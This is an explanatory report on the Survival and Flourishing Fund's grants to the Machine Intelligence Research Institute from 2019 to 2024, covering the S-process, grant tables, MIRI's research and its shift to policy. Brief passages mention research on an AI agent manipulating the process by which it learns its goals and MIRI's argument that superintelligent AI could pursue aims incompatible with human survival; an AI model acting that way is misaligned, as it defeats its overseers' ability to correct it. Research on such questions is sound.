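# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2019–2024

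## The fund, its grant process and MIRI

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds for organisations that work on humanity's long-term survival, many of them concerned with risks from artificial intelligence. Most of its money comes from one donor, Jaan Tallinn. Between 2019 and 2024, SFF recommended $937,000 in grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety. The total is multi-million-dollar, as people often describe it, only if one includes money that MIRI took in for other projects or a conditional pledge of $1,607,000 from 2025.

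MIRI is a donation-funded nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. MIRI worries that an AI system much more capable than people would pursue aims its makers did not intend and could no longer correct. For most of its history, it worked on this problem through mathematics, especially agent foundations, the study of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and stay aligned with its makers' aims.

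Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype. He has spent much of the resulting fortune on reducing existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. Before SFF existed, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on these risks, used his donations to make grants to organisations.

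BERI then handed that job on to SFF, which started in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from BERI. The money had originally come from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and co-developed its way of choosing grants. He had earlier been a research fellow at MIRI, so the people behind the fund knew the organization well.

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, brings in assessors, whom it calls Recommenders, runs the software that combines their judgements, and publishes the result. The donors, whom it calls Funders, then decide whether to pay. The Funders' priorities guide the Recommenders, who may still back work outside them. Some money is held under SFF's own name in a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity whose donor gives the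 money up permanently and then advises the charity where to send it. This account let SFF act as a Funder in its early rounds, presumably with money BERI had given it.

The Funders have changed from round to round. Tallinn and SFF's own account provided the money in late 2019. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, joined them in 2020, but by the first half of 2022 Tallinn was the only Funder left. Others have since joined, most recently Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, in 2026. The sums have also grown considerably. SFF expects its 2026 main round alone to distribute $63.64 million.

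### The S-process

SFF determines its grant amounts using the S-process, short for “Simulation Process”. Its software simulates many ways the Funders could delegate their money to the Recommenders. In the early years, a round usually had six Recommenders.

A Recommender first reads the applications and enters a marginal value function for each applicant, a curve showing the value of one more dollar at each level of funding the applicant might already have. The curve normally slopes downwards, since the first dollars might pay for a researcher the charity badly needs and the last ones only for a larger reserve. In the second half of 2021, a Recommender drew the curve by setting the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars that would be of any use, and the bend of the line between those two points. Holding money for a later round was also an option with its own curve, so a Recommender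 who found the applicants weak could return money to the Funders.

The Recommenders then question applicants, discuss their reasons with each other and revise their curves until a deadline, when the curves become final. Discussion can change a curve substantially, but the group doesn't have to agree at the end.

The Funders also fill in curves, which state how valuable it would be to let each Recommender direct one more dollar. SFF explained in its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) that these curves set the weight of each Recommender, and that Funders could weight them unequally. In the second half of 2021, for example, the most influential Recommender directed about twice as much money as the least influential, excluding money returned to the Funders.

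Software allocates the money. In that same round, it in effect had the Recommenders take turns, each giving $1,000 to the applicant with the highest marginal value on that Recommender's own curves, until the money ran out. Because the curves slope down, each $1,000 an applicant receives slightly lowers the value of the next $1,000.

After this, the Funders can still adjust the amounts. According to the *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), they also reserve the right to make grants that the process did not endorse, using what they learned from it. The recommendations that the S-process calculates are therefore not binding.

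The early rounds also included a veto. Any single Recommender could block the group's public endorsement of a grant, and SFF would then leave it off the published list. A Funder could still make the grant, so totals based on the published results may omit some grants that came out of those rounds. The *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) still described the veto, but the *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) no longer mentioned it. In the first half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) used a milder measure, putting an asterisk beside any grant that at least one Recommender wished to disown in public.

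### Why one enthusiast is enough

The S-process gives each Recommender a share of the money to spend on the applicants they like best, so an applicant needs only one strong supporter, not the majority it would need from a committee that votes. SFF says it designed the process this way and warns that its recommendations “do not especially represent the ‘average’ opinion of the group in any sense”.

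To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose one Recommender has $300,000 to allocate and cares about two applicants, MIRI and a second charity. She values the first dollar to MIRI at 1, and the value of each further dollar falls linearly to 0 at $400,000, so once MIRI has x dollars, its next dollar is worth 1 − x/400,000. She values the first dollar to the second charity at 0.5, and the value falls linearly to 0 at $200,000, so once that charity has y dollars, its next dollar is worth 0.5 − y/400,000.

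The first $200,000 all goes to MIRI, because until then MIRI's next dollar is worth more than 0.5, the most a dollar to the second charity can be worth. At $200,000 the two values are equal, and because both lines fall at the same rate, the remaining $100,000 splits evenly. MIRI ends with $250,000 and the second charity with $50,000, and the next dollar is worth 0.375 at either (1 − 0.625 for MIRI, 0.5 − 0.125 for the other). By her own valuations she cannot do better, because moving a dollar from one charity to the other would take it from a use worth 0.375 to one worth slightly less.

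A second Recommender with another $300,000 might think MIRI's work worthless, enter 0 for every dollar of it, and spend his whole share on a third charity that the first Recommender doesn't value at all. His zeros would not affect her turns, and MIRI would still get its $250,000. A vote between the two would end in a tie. If SFF averaged their curves, MIRI's first dollar would start at 0.5 instead of 1, and MIRI would probably get less.

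He might even raise MIRI's grant by accident. Suppose he prefers the second charity and gives it his money. He meets its needs, as she sees them, before she would have started funding it, so all $300,000 of hers goes to MIRI. The grant would shrink if the Funder had less faith in her judgement. If the Funder gave her only $150,000 to allocate, MIRI would get $150,000.

In 2024, SFF had twelve Recommenders in three tracks: six in the Main Track, three in the Fairness Track and three in the Freedom Track. It also added a simulated "synthetic mean Recommender", whose curves were the equally weighted average of all twelve Recommenders' curves. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a total recommendation of $54,000 for MIRI, all of it from the Freedom Track. The nine Recommenders in the other two tracks directed nothing to MIRI, and neither did the synthetic mean Recommender.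 SFF broke the figures down only by track, so the support may have come from one, two or three Recommenders.

A grant on SFF's list is good evidence that somebody with money to direct thought well of MIRI, but weak evidence of what the Recommenders thought as a group. A missing grant could mean that no Recommender was keen, that the keen ones preferred to spend their share elsewhere, or (up to early 2021) that somebody used the veto, and outsiders can seldom find out which. In the second half of 2020, when MIRI got its largest direct grant of the period, only two of the six Recommenders agreed to let SFF name them, and SFF published the amounts without the curves behind them.

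### Reading SFF's list

The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps a list of recommended grants on its homepage, with one line for each grant or group of grants to an applicant. Here are two of its lines, set side by side:

| Column in SFF's list | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| Round | SFF-2024 | SFF-2021-H1 |
| Source | Jaan Tallinn | Jed McCaleb |
| Organisation | MIRI | AI Impacts |
| Amount | $54,000 | $82,000 |
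| Receiving charity | MIRI | MIRI |
| Purpose | General support | General support of AI Impacts |

The round gives the year and, if SFF held more than one round that year, the half or quarter. H1 is the first half and Q4 is the last quarter. The source is the Funder, and the organisation is the applicant whose work the Recommenders assessed. The receiving charity is the registered charity that receives the money, and the purpose is what the money is for.

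The first line is a direct grant, with MIRI as both the organisation and the receiving charity. Its purpose is general support, so MIRI may spend it on any of its work. The second line is a pass-through grant. MIRI receives the $82,000, but the money is for AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI is likely to develop, partly by surveying AI researchers. Projects of this kind needed a host because the *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) required every applicant to have charity status already or be part of an organisation that had it.

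A search of the list for MIRI's name finds both sorts of line, which probably explains the larger totals. The organisation column distinguishes them. A pass-through grant pays for AI Impacts' work, and the Recommenders who backed it may have had no view of MIRI's own research, or a low one. Some lines name two receiving charities. In 2024 SFF recommended $103,000 for the research of Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, with MIRI and Ashgro, a charity that hosts other people's projects, as the receiving charities. This grant was also for a named programme, so it does not count as general support of MIRI.

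A double dagger (‡) beside an amount on the homepage marks a matching pledge, which the Funder pays only if the organisation raises money from other donors. MIRI's 2025 award is entirely a matching pledge.

An entry on SFF's list, even without a dagger, is a recommendation, not proof of payment. SFF warns in its announcements that some grants might not happen if the Funder finds them too difficult or slow to arrange, and that it might add others later. Confirming a payment requires the accounts of the payer or the recipient. Tallinn can also give to MIRI outside the S-process, and SFF's list need not show those gifts.

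Speculation Grants, early payments that individual grantmakers can approve before a round has finished, further complicate the amounts. SFF subtracts the early payment from whatever the next round recommends, and an applicant keeps the whole payment if the recommendation is lower. SFF started these grants in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and a combined budget of about $4 million, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) reports that by February 2025 the program had about 40 grantmakers, including Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and roughly $20 million.

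MIRI's $54,000 for 2024 therefore includes a Speculation Grant of $40,000, which left $14,000 to pay after the round. Adding the $40,000 to the $54,000 would count it twice. For some other applicants, the amount on the homepage is the early payment, which has little to do with the Recommenders' verdict. The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University is listed there with $480,000 for 2024, although only $32,000 was recommended in the round itself.

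The homepage list is also incomplete for the last quarter of 2019, the start of the period. It shows the 14 grants from SFF's own account and none from Tallinn, but SFF listed another 15 grants from Tallinn, worth $1,090,000 in total, when it announced that round. None of the 15 was for MIRI's own work, but one was a $30,000 pass-through grant for AI Impacts, so a total of MIRI's pass-through money based only on the homepage is $30,000 too low.

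## Grants from 2019 to 2023 and the research they supported

SFF ran ten rounds between the third quarter of 2019 and the end of 2023. In them, it recommended $883,000 for MIRI itself, all in 2020, and $1,350,000 for AI Impacts, with MIRI as the receiving charity. The amounts below come from the list on SFF's homepage, except the $30,000 for AI Impacts from late 2019, which is missing from it.

| Round | Direct grants to MIRI | Pass-through grants for AI Impacts | Funders |
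|---|---|---|---|
| SFF-2019-Q3 | $0 | $0 | |
| SFF-2019-Q4 | $0 | $100,000 | SFF's own account $70,000; Tallinn $30,000 |
| SFF-2020-H1 | $340,000 | $60,000 | For MIRI: Tallinn $280,000; McCaleb $40,000; SFF's own account $20,000. For AI Impacts: Tallinn $40,000; McCaleb $20,000 |
| SFF-2020-H2 | $543,000 | $0 | Tallinn |
| SFF-2021-H1 | $0 | $303,000 | Tallinn $221,000; McCaleb $82,000 |
| SFF-2021-H2 | $0 | $0 | |
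| SFF-2022-H1 | $0 | $0 | |
| SFF-2022-H2 | $0 | $546,000 | Tallinn |
| SFF-2023-H1 | $0 | $0 | |
| SFF-2023-H2 | $0 | $341,000 | Tallinn $179,000; Future of Life Institute $162,000 |
| Total | $883,000 | $1,350,000 | |

MIRI received the second-largest amount in both of the 2020 rounds. *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March*, a forum post advertising the first round, gave a planned total of $0.8 million to $1.5 million, but the grants on SFF's list for that round add up to $1.82 million. MIRI's share was $340,000, behind $430,000 for LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. In the second round, MIRI received $543,000, behind $779,000 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

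MIRI's figures nearly match SFF's. The *May 2020 Newsletter* (2020) gives the same $340,000 for the first award. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) puts the second award at $563,000 and the year's total at $903,000, which is $20,000 more than SFF lists. A Funder may have added a grant that SFF's list omits, or one of the organisations may have made a mistake.

MIRI also received $300,000 in 2020 from BERI, the charity whose grantmaking SFF had largely taken over. The table leaves this out because the money didn't go through SFF. According to MIRI (2020), at the time of its 2019 fundraiser it expected about $600,000 from BERI early the next year. It may therefore have seen no need to approach SFF as well, which may help explain the empty cells for 2019, but this is speculation.

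### AI Impacts

AI Impacts was a project in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. It studies when AI will be able to do almost everything people can do, what will happen then, and how to make the change go well. These questions call for forecasting and history more than mathematics, and the project's work has little in common with MIRI's research at the time.

MIRI only hosts AI Impacts, so the pass-through grants did not directly pay for MIRI's own research. If MIRI would otherwise have funded AI Impacts itself, the grants freed some of its money for other uses.

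Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, was one of the six Recommenders in the first half of 2021, when the project received $303,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named her in its announcement but did not break the grants down by Recommender, so it is unclear whether she had any part in this grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported that $72,000 of Tallinn's $179,000 in the last round of the period was a Speculation Grant. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from powerful technologies, supplied the rest of that round's money for AI Impacts as a Funder. The hosting arrangement was still in place in SFF's 2026 round, when SFF recommended another $351,000 for the project through MIRI.

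### Agent foundations and Open Philanthropy's doubts

The $883,000 was general support for MIRI's work, which for most of the 2010s had mainly meant agent foundations.

One problem from this field is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. A computer could in principle settle whether the 10^40th decimal digit of π is a 7, but the calculation is far too long to run. Somebody who had to bet on a 7 would put the chance at about one in ten. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because it gives probability 1 to every statement that follows from the axioms and 0 to every statement that contradicts them. A reasoner who followed its rules exactly would have to finish the calculation before betting.

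Researchers call this problem logical uncertainty. One in ten is an easy guess for a single digit, but a general method is much harder to find. It would have to give sensible probabilities for any mathematical statement, keep them consistent with each other (the chances of the ten possible digits have to add up to 1), and improve them as new proofs come in.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Andrew Critch, who later set up SFF, proposed a standard for such a method, which they called logical induction. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. Suppose a reasoner sells tickets for "this digit is a 7" at $0.05 each, for a long series of distant digits. A trader who buys 1,000 of them spends $50 and eventually collects about $100, because about a tenth of the digits are sevens. Logical induction requires prices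 that no reasonably fast trading procedure can exploit in this way forever while risking only a limited sum. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce such prices, although theirs is much too slow to use.

MIRI cared about this because an AI system that rewrites itself or builds a successor has to predict what a program will do. The program's behaviour is a mathematical fact, but the system usually cannot compute all of it beforehand. Without a theory of how to reason well about such facts, it is hard to say when a system could trust its successor to keep the same aims.

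People disagreed about whether any of this research would make real AI systems safer. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, examined the question in 2016. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, four of which were about logical uncertainty. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the reviews, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

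The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared all of it to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. One paper, on software that can check proofs about itself, impressed its reviewer. The advisers also doubted that solving these problems was crucial to AI safety. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. AI has since advanced through deep learning, which supports this criticism.

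The review had weak points, however. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. The logical induction result, which MIRI thought better than its older work, was still unpublished and confidential, so only Dewey and one adviser, Paul Christiano, reviewed it. Open Philanthropy called its own view of the agenda's relevance tentative.

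It gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, and decided against that because of its doubts about the research. It had several reasons to give something anyway:

- Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it.
- MIRI was bringing technically able people into a field that had very few of them, and its pessimism about standard approaches added some variety.
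- MIRI had described the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI system the aims its makers intend, in detail as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention.
- Some of its staff had just begun a second agenda based on machine learning, which might turn out better.

Part of the money was also a thank-you for the time MIRI had put into the review. But Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

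Under the S-process, one Recommender as optimistic as Christiano might have been enough for a larger grant. But despite its doubts, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more than SFF did. In April 2020 it awarded MIRI $7.7 million over two years. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's total support by July 2022 at more than $14.7 million, compared with nearly $900,000 from SFF.

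### The private research

By the time SFF began funding MIRI, agent foundations was no longer MIRI's largest effort. In 2017 MIRI had started a new set of projects that it said relied much more on hands-on programming. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default, partly because insights into building an understandable mind might also help others build a dangerous one sooner.

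Outsiders therefore knew the aims only in general terms. MIRI said it was looking for new low-level foundations for optimisation and for parts of cognition that people could make transparent, and was experimenting with particular alignment problems. Nate Soares, then its executive director, later said the research he was most excited about sought a practical basis for AI other than gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts a network's internal numbers in many small steps, each of which slightly reduces its errors, and produces a working system whose inner workings nobody designed. MIRI wanted a system whose makers would understand what its parts were doing.

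In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's review of 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether the cause was how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. They stopped partly because they expected advanced AI to arrive before research at this pace could be useful. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the project and others moved to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported the same thing more briefly.

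Nobody outside MIRI could check the research, but its announcement that its main project had failed is easy to believe, because an organisation that depends on donations has little to gain from saying so. The secrecy also left Recommenders with unusually little public information in 2020. A Recommender who wanted to fund MIRI would have had to rely on private conversations, its older work or trust in the people there.

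MIRI published some research that year but warned that it was not representative of the whole. It considered two pieces the most interesting. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames is a mathematical description of agency. The usual model has an agent and an environment joined by a fixed input and output channel, while Garrabrant lets the boundary between them depend on how one chooses to divide up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true one. A standard Bayesian reasoner shifts probability among a list of possible worlds, which may not work well if the real world isn't on the list.

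Other publications were closer to mainstream AI. Evan Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI with machine learning. Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate, worked with three DeepMind researchers on how an agent might manipulate the process by which it learns its goals.

SFF's money went into the same budget as other donors' money, so no particular paper or project can be attributed to it. That budget also covered the cost of moving staff from Berkeley to more rural places during the COVID-19 pandemic. The $340,000 arrived while the 2017 projects were still running. MIRI announced the second award on 21 December 2020, in the same post where it called those projects largely a failure, and said the award would support research "going forward". Most of the $543,000 therefore probably paid for the search for a new direction rather than for the 2017 projects.

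Not everyone at MIRI regrets this period. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI safety discuss agency. The employee also thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing.

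### Why the direct grants stopped

SFF recommended no direct grant to MIRI in any of the six rounds from 2021 to 2023. A shortage of money cannot explain this. In its *SFF-2021-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021), the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $9 million to $10 million, more than twice the previous round's total. There was also no practical obstacle to paying MIRI, which received money for AI Impacts in three of the six rounds.

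The best-documented reason is that MIRI was hardly asking donors for money. It held no fundraiser at the end of 2020, and said it would wait to make its case until its plans were more solid. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the version of its review posted on LessWrong, described its funding situation as "good". MIRI did not run another fundraiser until December 2025 (*Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026). MIRI (2024) attributed the lack of fundraising to the large donations of 2020 and 2021, and to a smaller research programme while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. It only began to turn towards public communication and policy in 2023.

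Much of the 2021 money came from two cryptocurrency gifts worth about $20 million in total. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced them on 13 May. Applications for SFF's first round that year were due on 13 March, so the gifts explain MIRI's absence from that round only if MIRI knew about them early. It could not have known about Buterin's gift, which was a surprise and arrived the day before the announcement. It might have known about the larger one, because that gift came with yearly spending limits that presumably had to be agreed on first. The dates fit this explanation much better from the second half of 2021 onwards.

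None of this shows whether MIRI applied. SFF publishes the grants it recommends but not the applications, and neither organisation seems to have said publicly whether there was one. The lack of a fundraiser doesn't settle the question, since MIRI accepted SFF's $543,000 in the same winter that it decided not to hold one. If MIRI did apply, the Recommenders may have seen little value in adding to its reserves, or may not have wanted to fund a programme whose direction was still undecided. In the first half of 2021, someone could also have vetoed a grant.

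It seems more likely that MIRI didn't apply in most of these rounds, since it had reserves and no settled plan to describe. This is conjecture, and it is weakest for 2023, when the gifts were two years old and MIRI had a new strategy that would soon need staff. MIRI was also not among that year's recipients of Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that ran alongside SFF's second round and also had Tallinn as its largest Funder.

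## MIRI's turn to communication and policy, and the grants from 2024

MIRI was changing its focus in 2023, when SFF recommended no grants to it. For two decades, until around 2022 by its own account (MIRI, 2025), its main aim had been to work out how people could build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments would have to stop the race to build such systems.

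Yudkowsky opened the public campaign in early 2023 with an article in *TIME* and a TED talk. In the article, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the largest AI training runs and argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. In December 2023, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in a US Senate forum on AI and "doomsday scenarios". In his *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) still introduced MIRI as an organisation that studies the technical challenges of making AI safe.

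In January 2024 MIRI published a strategy that put policy and communication ahead of research. In a May post about its communications, it gave the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) dates the "strategy pivot" to 2024, though the public campaign had begun about a year earlier.

MIRI dissolved its agent foundations team during this change, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was a Recommender in SFF's 2024 round (*The Big Nonprofits Post*, 2024). Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, whose research MIRI had funded, had to find money elsewhere. Sam Eisenstat continued to work at MIRI, with SFF grants for his own programme.

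Most of MIRI's research now comes from its technical governance team, which studies how a halt could work in practice. The team began with broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power that frontier AI needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, then set out a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. The plan relies on the very large number of specialised chips needed to train a frontier model. Inspectors could in principle track these chips and check what their owners use them for.

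In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. They argue that developers grow an AI system more than they design it, so nobody chooses its eventual aims or can reliably identify them afterwards. A system far more capable than people could then pursue aims incompatible with human survival. They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone will die.

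The book became a bestseller. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists admirers as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The book cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it earned.

### Objections to the new strategy

Whether a worldwide halt is worth pursuing depends mostly on how likely one thinks it is that superintelligence would kill everyone. People who agree with MIRI that this is almost certain will accept nearly any sacrifice to prevent it, while someone who puts the chance at 10% might want strict safety rules but would also consider the medicines and wealth that a halt would delay. Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously, but wrote in 2024 that an outright pause was nowhere near the best policy at the time.

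MIRI's governance team compared four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and found that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. The comparison probably depends on the same high estimate of the danger, so it may not persuade anyone who starts from a lower one.

A halt would also require the United States and China to trust each other, or at least to trust the inspections. MIRI has collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures that show an interest in global AI governance. These are some evidence that talks are possible, but a government can make such statements without committing to much. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. That is much less than MIRI wants, but it makes MIRI's position look less eccentric than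 it did in 2023.

It is also hard to tell whether the advocacy works. MIRI reports that its conversations with policymakers have become more productive, and that members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. Outsiders cannot check these private conversations, and politicians might have grown more worried anyway as AI improved. MIRI says it "remains to be seen" how much of this will lead to action.

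Some donors raised this problem in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. Someone replying from MIRI's side conceded that people who want to buy a specific, measurable product should give MIRI less. They described MIRI's work as a set of experiments, many of which would fail and a few of which might succeed spectacularly. This is a reasonable way to run a charity, but it requires donors to trust MIRI's judgement, much as the secret research did before 2020.

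### The 2024 round

SFF's 2024 round was the first after MIRI announced its new strategy, and MIRI did poorly in it. Its $54,000 was under 2% of the money that the Freedom Track directed. Several other groups that try to influence AI policy or public opinion did much better:

| Organisation | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic mean Recommender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
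| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,508,000 | $42,000 | $0 | $71,000 | $1,621,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $1,050,000 | $19,000 | $0 | $77,000 | $1,146,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,037,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | $28,000 | $1,083,000 |
| Palisade Research | $586,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $586,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | $185,000 | $64,000 | $0 | $39,000 | $288,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $0 | $142,000 | $0 | $0 | $142,000 |
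| MIRI | $0 | $54,000 | $0 | $0 | $54,000 |
| Encode Justice | $0 | $21,000 | $0 | $29,000 | $50,000 |

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund received 30 times as much as MIRI. SFF's Initiative Committee, a separate route for recommending grants, also gave it $1,000,000 that year and gave MIRI nothing. The Recommenders were therefore willing to fund policy work, and MIRI's move into policy cannot by itself explain its small grant.

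The Action Fund had some clear advantages. US law limits how much an ordinary charity may spend on political activity, but the Action Fund's legal form leaves it freer to lobby. It had also just played a key part in the campaign for SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, whereas MIRI wanted an international treaty that no government was close to signing.

MIRI also needed the money less. At the end of 2024, it said its reserves would last about two years. This is probably the main reason the grant was small, although some Recommenders may have disliked the idea of a halt.

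Mowshowitz warned donors against this sort of reasoning. He argued that donors who look only at what the next dollar would do reward organisations that put their most important work at risk and punish those that protect it. He placed MIRI in his highest confidence class and thought it could probably make good use of more than $2 million. He strongly believed that donors should fund it to fight for a better future as it saw fit, even where he disagreed with its approach. But he advised people to give only if they shared its worldview, and he called its loss of faith in alignment research "not a good sign for the world".

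It is unclear from his praise whether he directed any of the $54,000 to MIRI. He was rating charities for outside donors, and he warned that he had not had enough time during the round to investigate all of them seriously. He had previously donated $25,010 to MIRI himself, according to its *Top Contributors*.

The $103,000 for Eisenstat's research in the same round was almost twice what SFF recommended for MIRI. It also came entirely from the Freedom Track, and $20,000 of it was an early Speculation Grant. Mowshowitz thought Eisenstat's earlier work justified supporting him and one more researcher of his choice. Just after MIRI closed its agent foundations team, SFF's Recommenders recommended more money for one agent foundations researcher there than for MIRI's new programme. The sums are too small to show that the Recommenders preferred the old strategy, but they clearly judged the two requests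 separately.

Support for Eisenstat grew to $593,000 in 2025, half of it through MIRI and half through Ashgro. In 2026 SFF recommended another $500,000, all through MIRI, with $65,000 from Tallinn and $435,000 from Moskovitz. The three grants total $1,196,000, more than SFF recommended for MIRI itself in all rounds from 2019 to 2024.

### The matching pledge of 2025

In 2025 SFF's support for MIRI rose from $54,000 to $1,607,000. Counting pledges in full, this was the third-largest award in the round, after those to the AI Futures Project and the AI Policy Institute. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) found even more good applications than the year before, many from organisations growing beyond SFF's ability to support them.

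MIRI was the only organisation on the list whose whole award was a matching pledge. Many others received an ordinary grant with a matching pledge on top. SFF would match each dollar that other donors gave MIRI by 31 December 2025, up to about $1.6 million.

A commenter who worked part-time for SFF wrote in a forum discussion of the fundraiser that any part of the pledge MIRI failed to match would go back to Tallinn. Speaking personally, the commenter guessed that SFF would have given MIRI somewhat less, though not a lot less, if MIRI had not asked for matching funds. SFF wanted to reward applicants who asked, because matching lets it rely partly on other donors' judgement and encourages charities to find more donors. If the guess is right, MIRI risked losing much of the money for the chance of a slightly larger grant.

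Under the pledge, a donor's gift of $100 brought MIRI $200, as long as the total stayed under the limit. Without that gift, Tallinn would have kept the second $100 and probably given it to something else he thought worthwhile, so directing it to MIRI was an improvement only if MIRI would use it better.

MIRI set a target of $6 million: $4.4 million from donors and the $1.6 million match. It was unsure how much it would raise because it did not know how many of its past funders would support communication and policy work. Donors had given only $514,853 by Christmas Eve, and if they had stopped there, about $1.09 million of the pledge would have returned to Tallinn. They gave another $1,287,584 from Christmas Day onwards, including $582,427 on 31 December.

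MIRI put the final total from donors at $1,802,437. Its first count, in January, was just over $1.6 million, barely enough for the full match, but it later added late cheques, employers' contributions and similar gifts. MIRI thinks many donors gave at the end to secure SFF's money. They may have, but American charities usually receive many gifts in the last days of the tax year, so nobody can say how much the pledge added.

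With $1,600,000 in matching, the fundraiser brought in $3,402,437, or 57% of the target. (MIRI also gives a total of $3,409,437, which uses the exact pledge of $1,607,000.) It was the largest fundraiser in MIRI's history, but donors gave about two-fifths of the $4.4 million MIRI had hoped to receive from them. MIRI suggested that a fall in cryptocurrency prices had kept away some of its usual supporters. Of roughly 350 donors, 195 were new, but the 155 who had given before supplied 62% of the money, so at least some of MIRI's old supporters were evidently willing to fund its new work.

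### Whether SFF paid for the change of strategy

The order of events makes it unlikely that SFF's money caused MIRI to change course. SFF recommended no direct grants to MIRI between 2021 and 2023, when MIRI was reconsidering its strategy and Yudkowsky began the public campaign. By the 2024 round, MIRI had already announced its new priorities, and $54,000 would not have paid for much of the work. MIRI raised the money for the 2025 match about three months after the book came out.

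SFF's 2020 grants may have helped MIRI's later campaign indirectly, as part of the money that let MIRI go six years without a fundraiser, but Open Philanthropy and the cryptocurrency donors gave far more. The 2020 Recommenders were assessing a technical research organisation, so they could hardly have been voting for a campaign that MIRI had not yet planned.

MIRI's new strategy may have influenced the 2025 pledge. By then MIRI had a book, a governance team and plans to hire, so the Recommenders had something new to fund. It had also spent some of its reserves, which would have made additional money more useful. The pledge helped pay for expanding the strategy, which MIRI had chosen well before.

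### Larger donors in 2026

Two other donors soon gave a combined total of about eight times SFF's pledge. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to reach the fundraiser's target, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz had been the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which had doubted MIRI's research ten years earlier.

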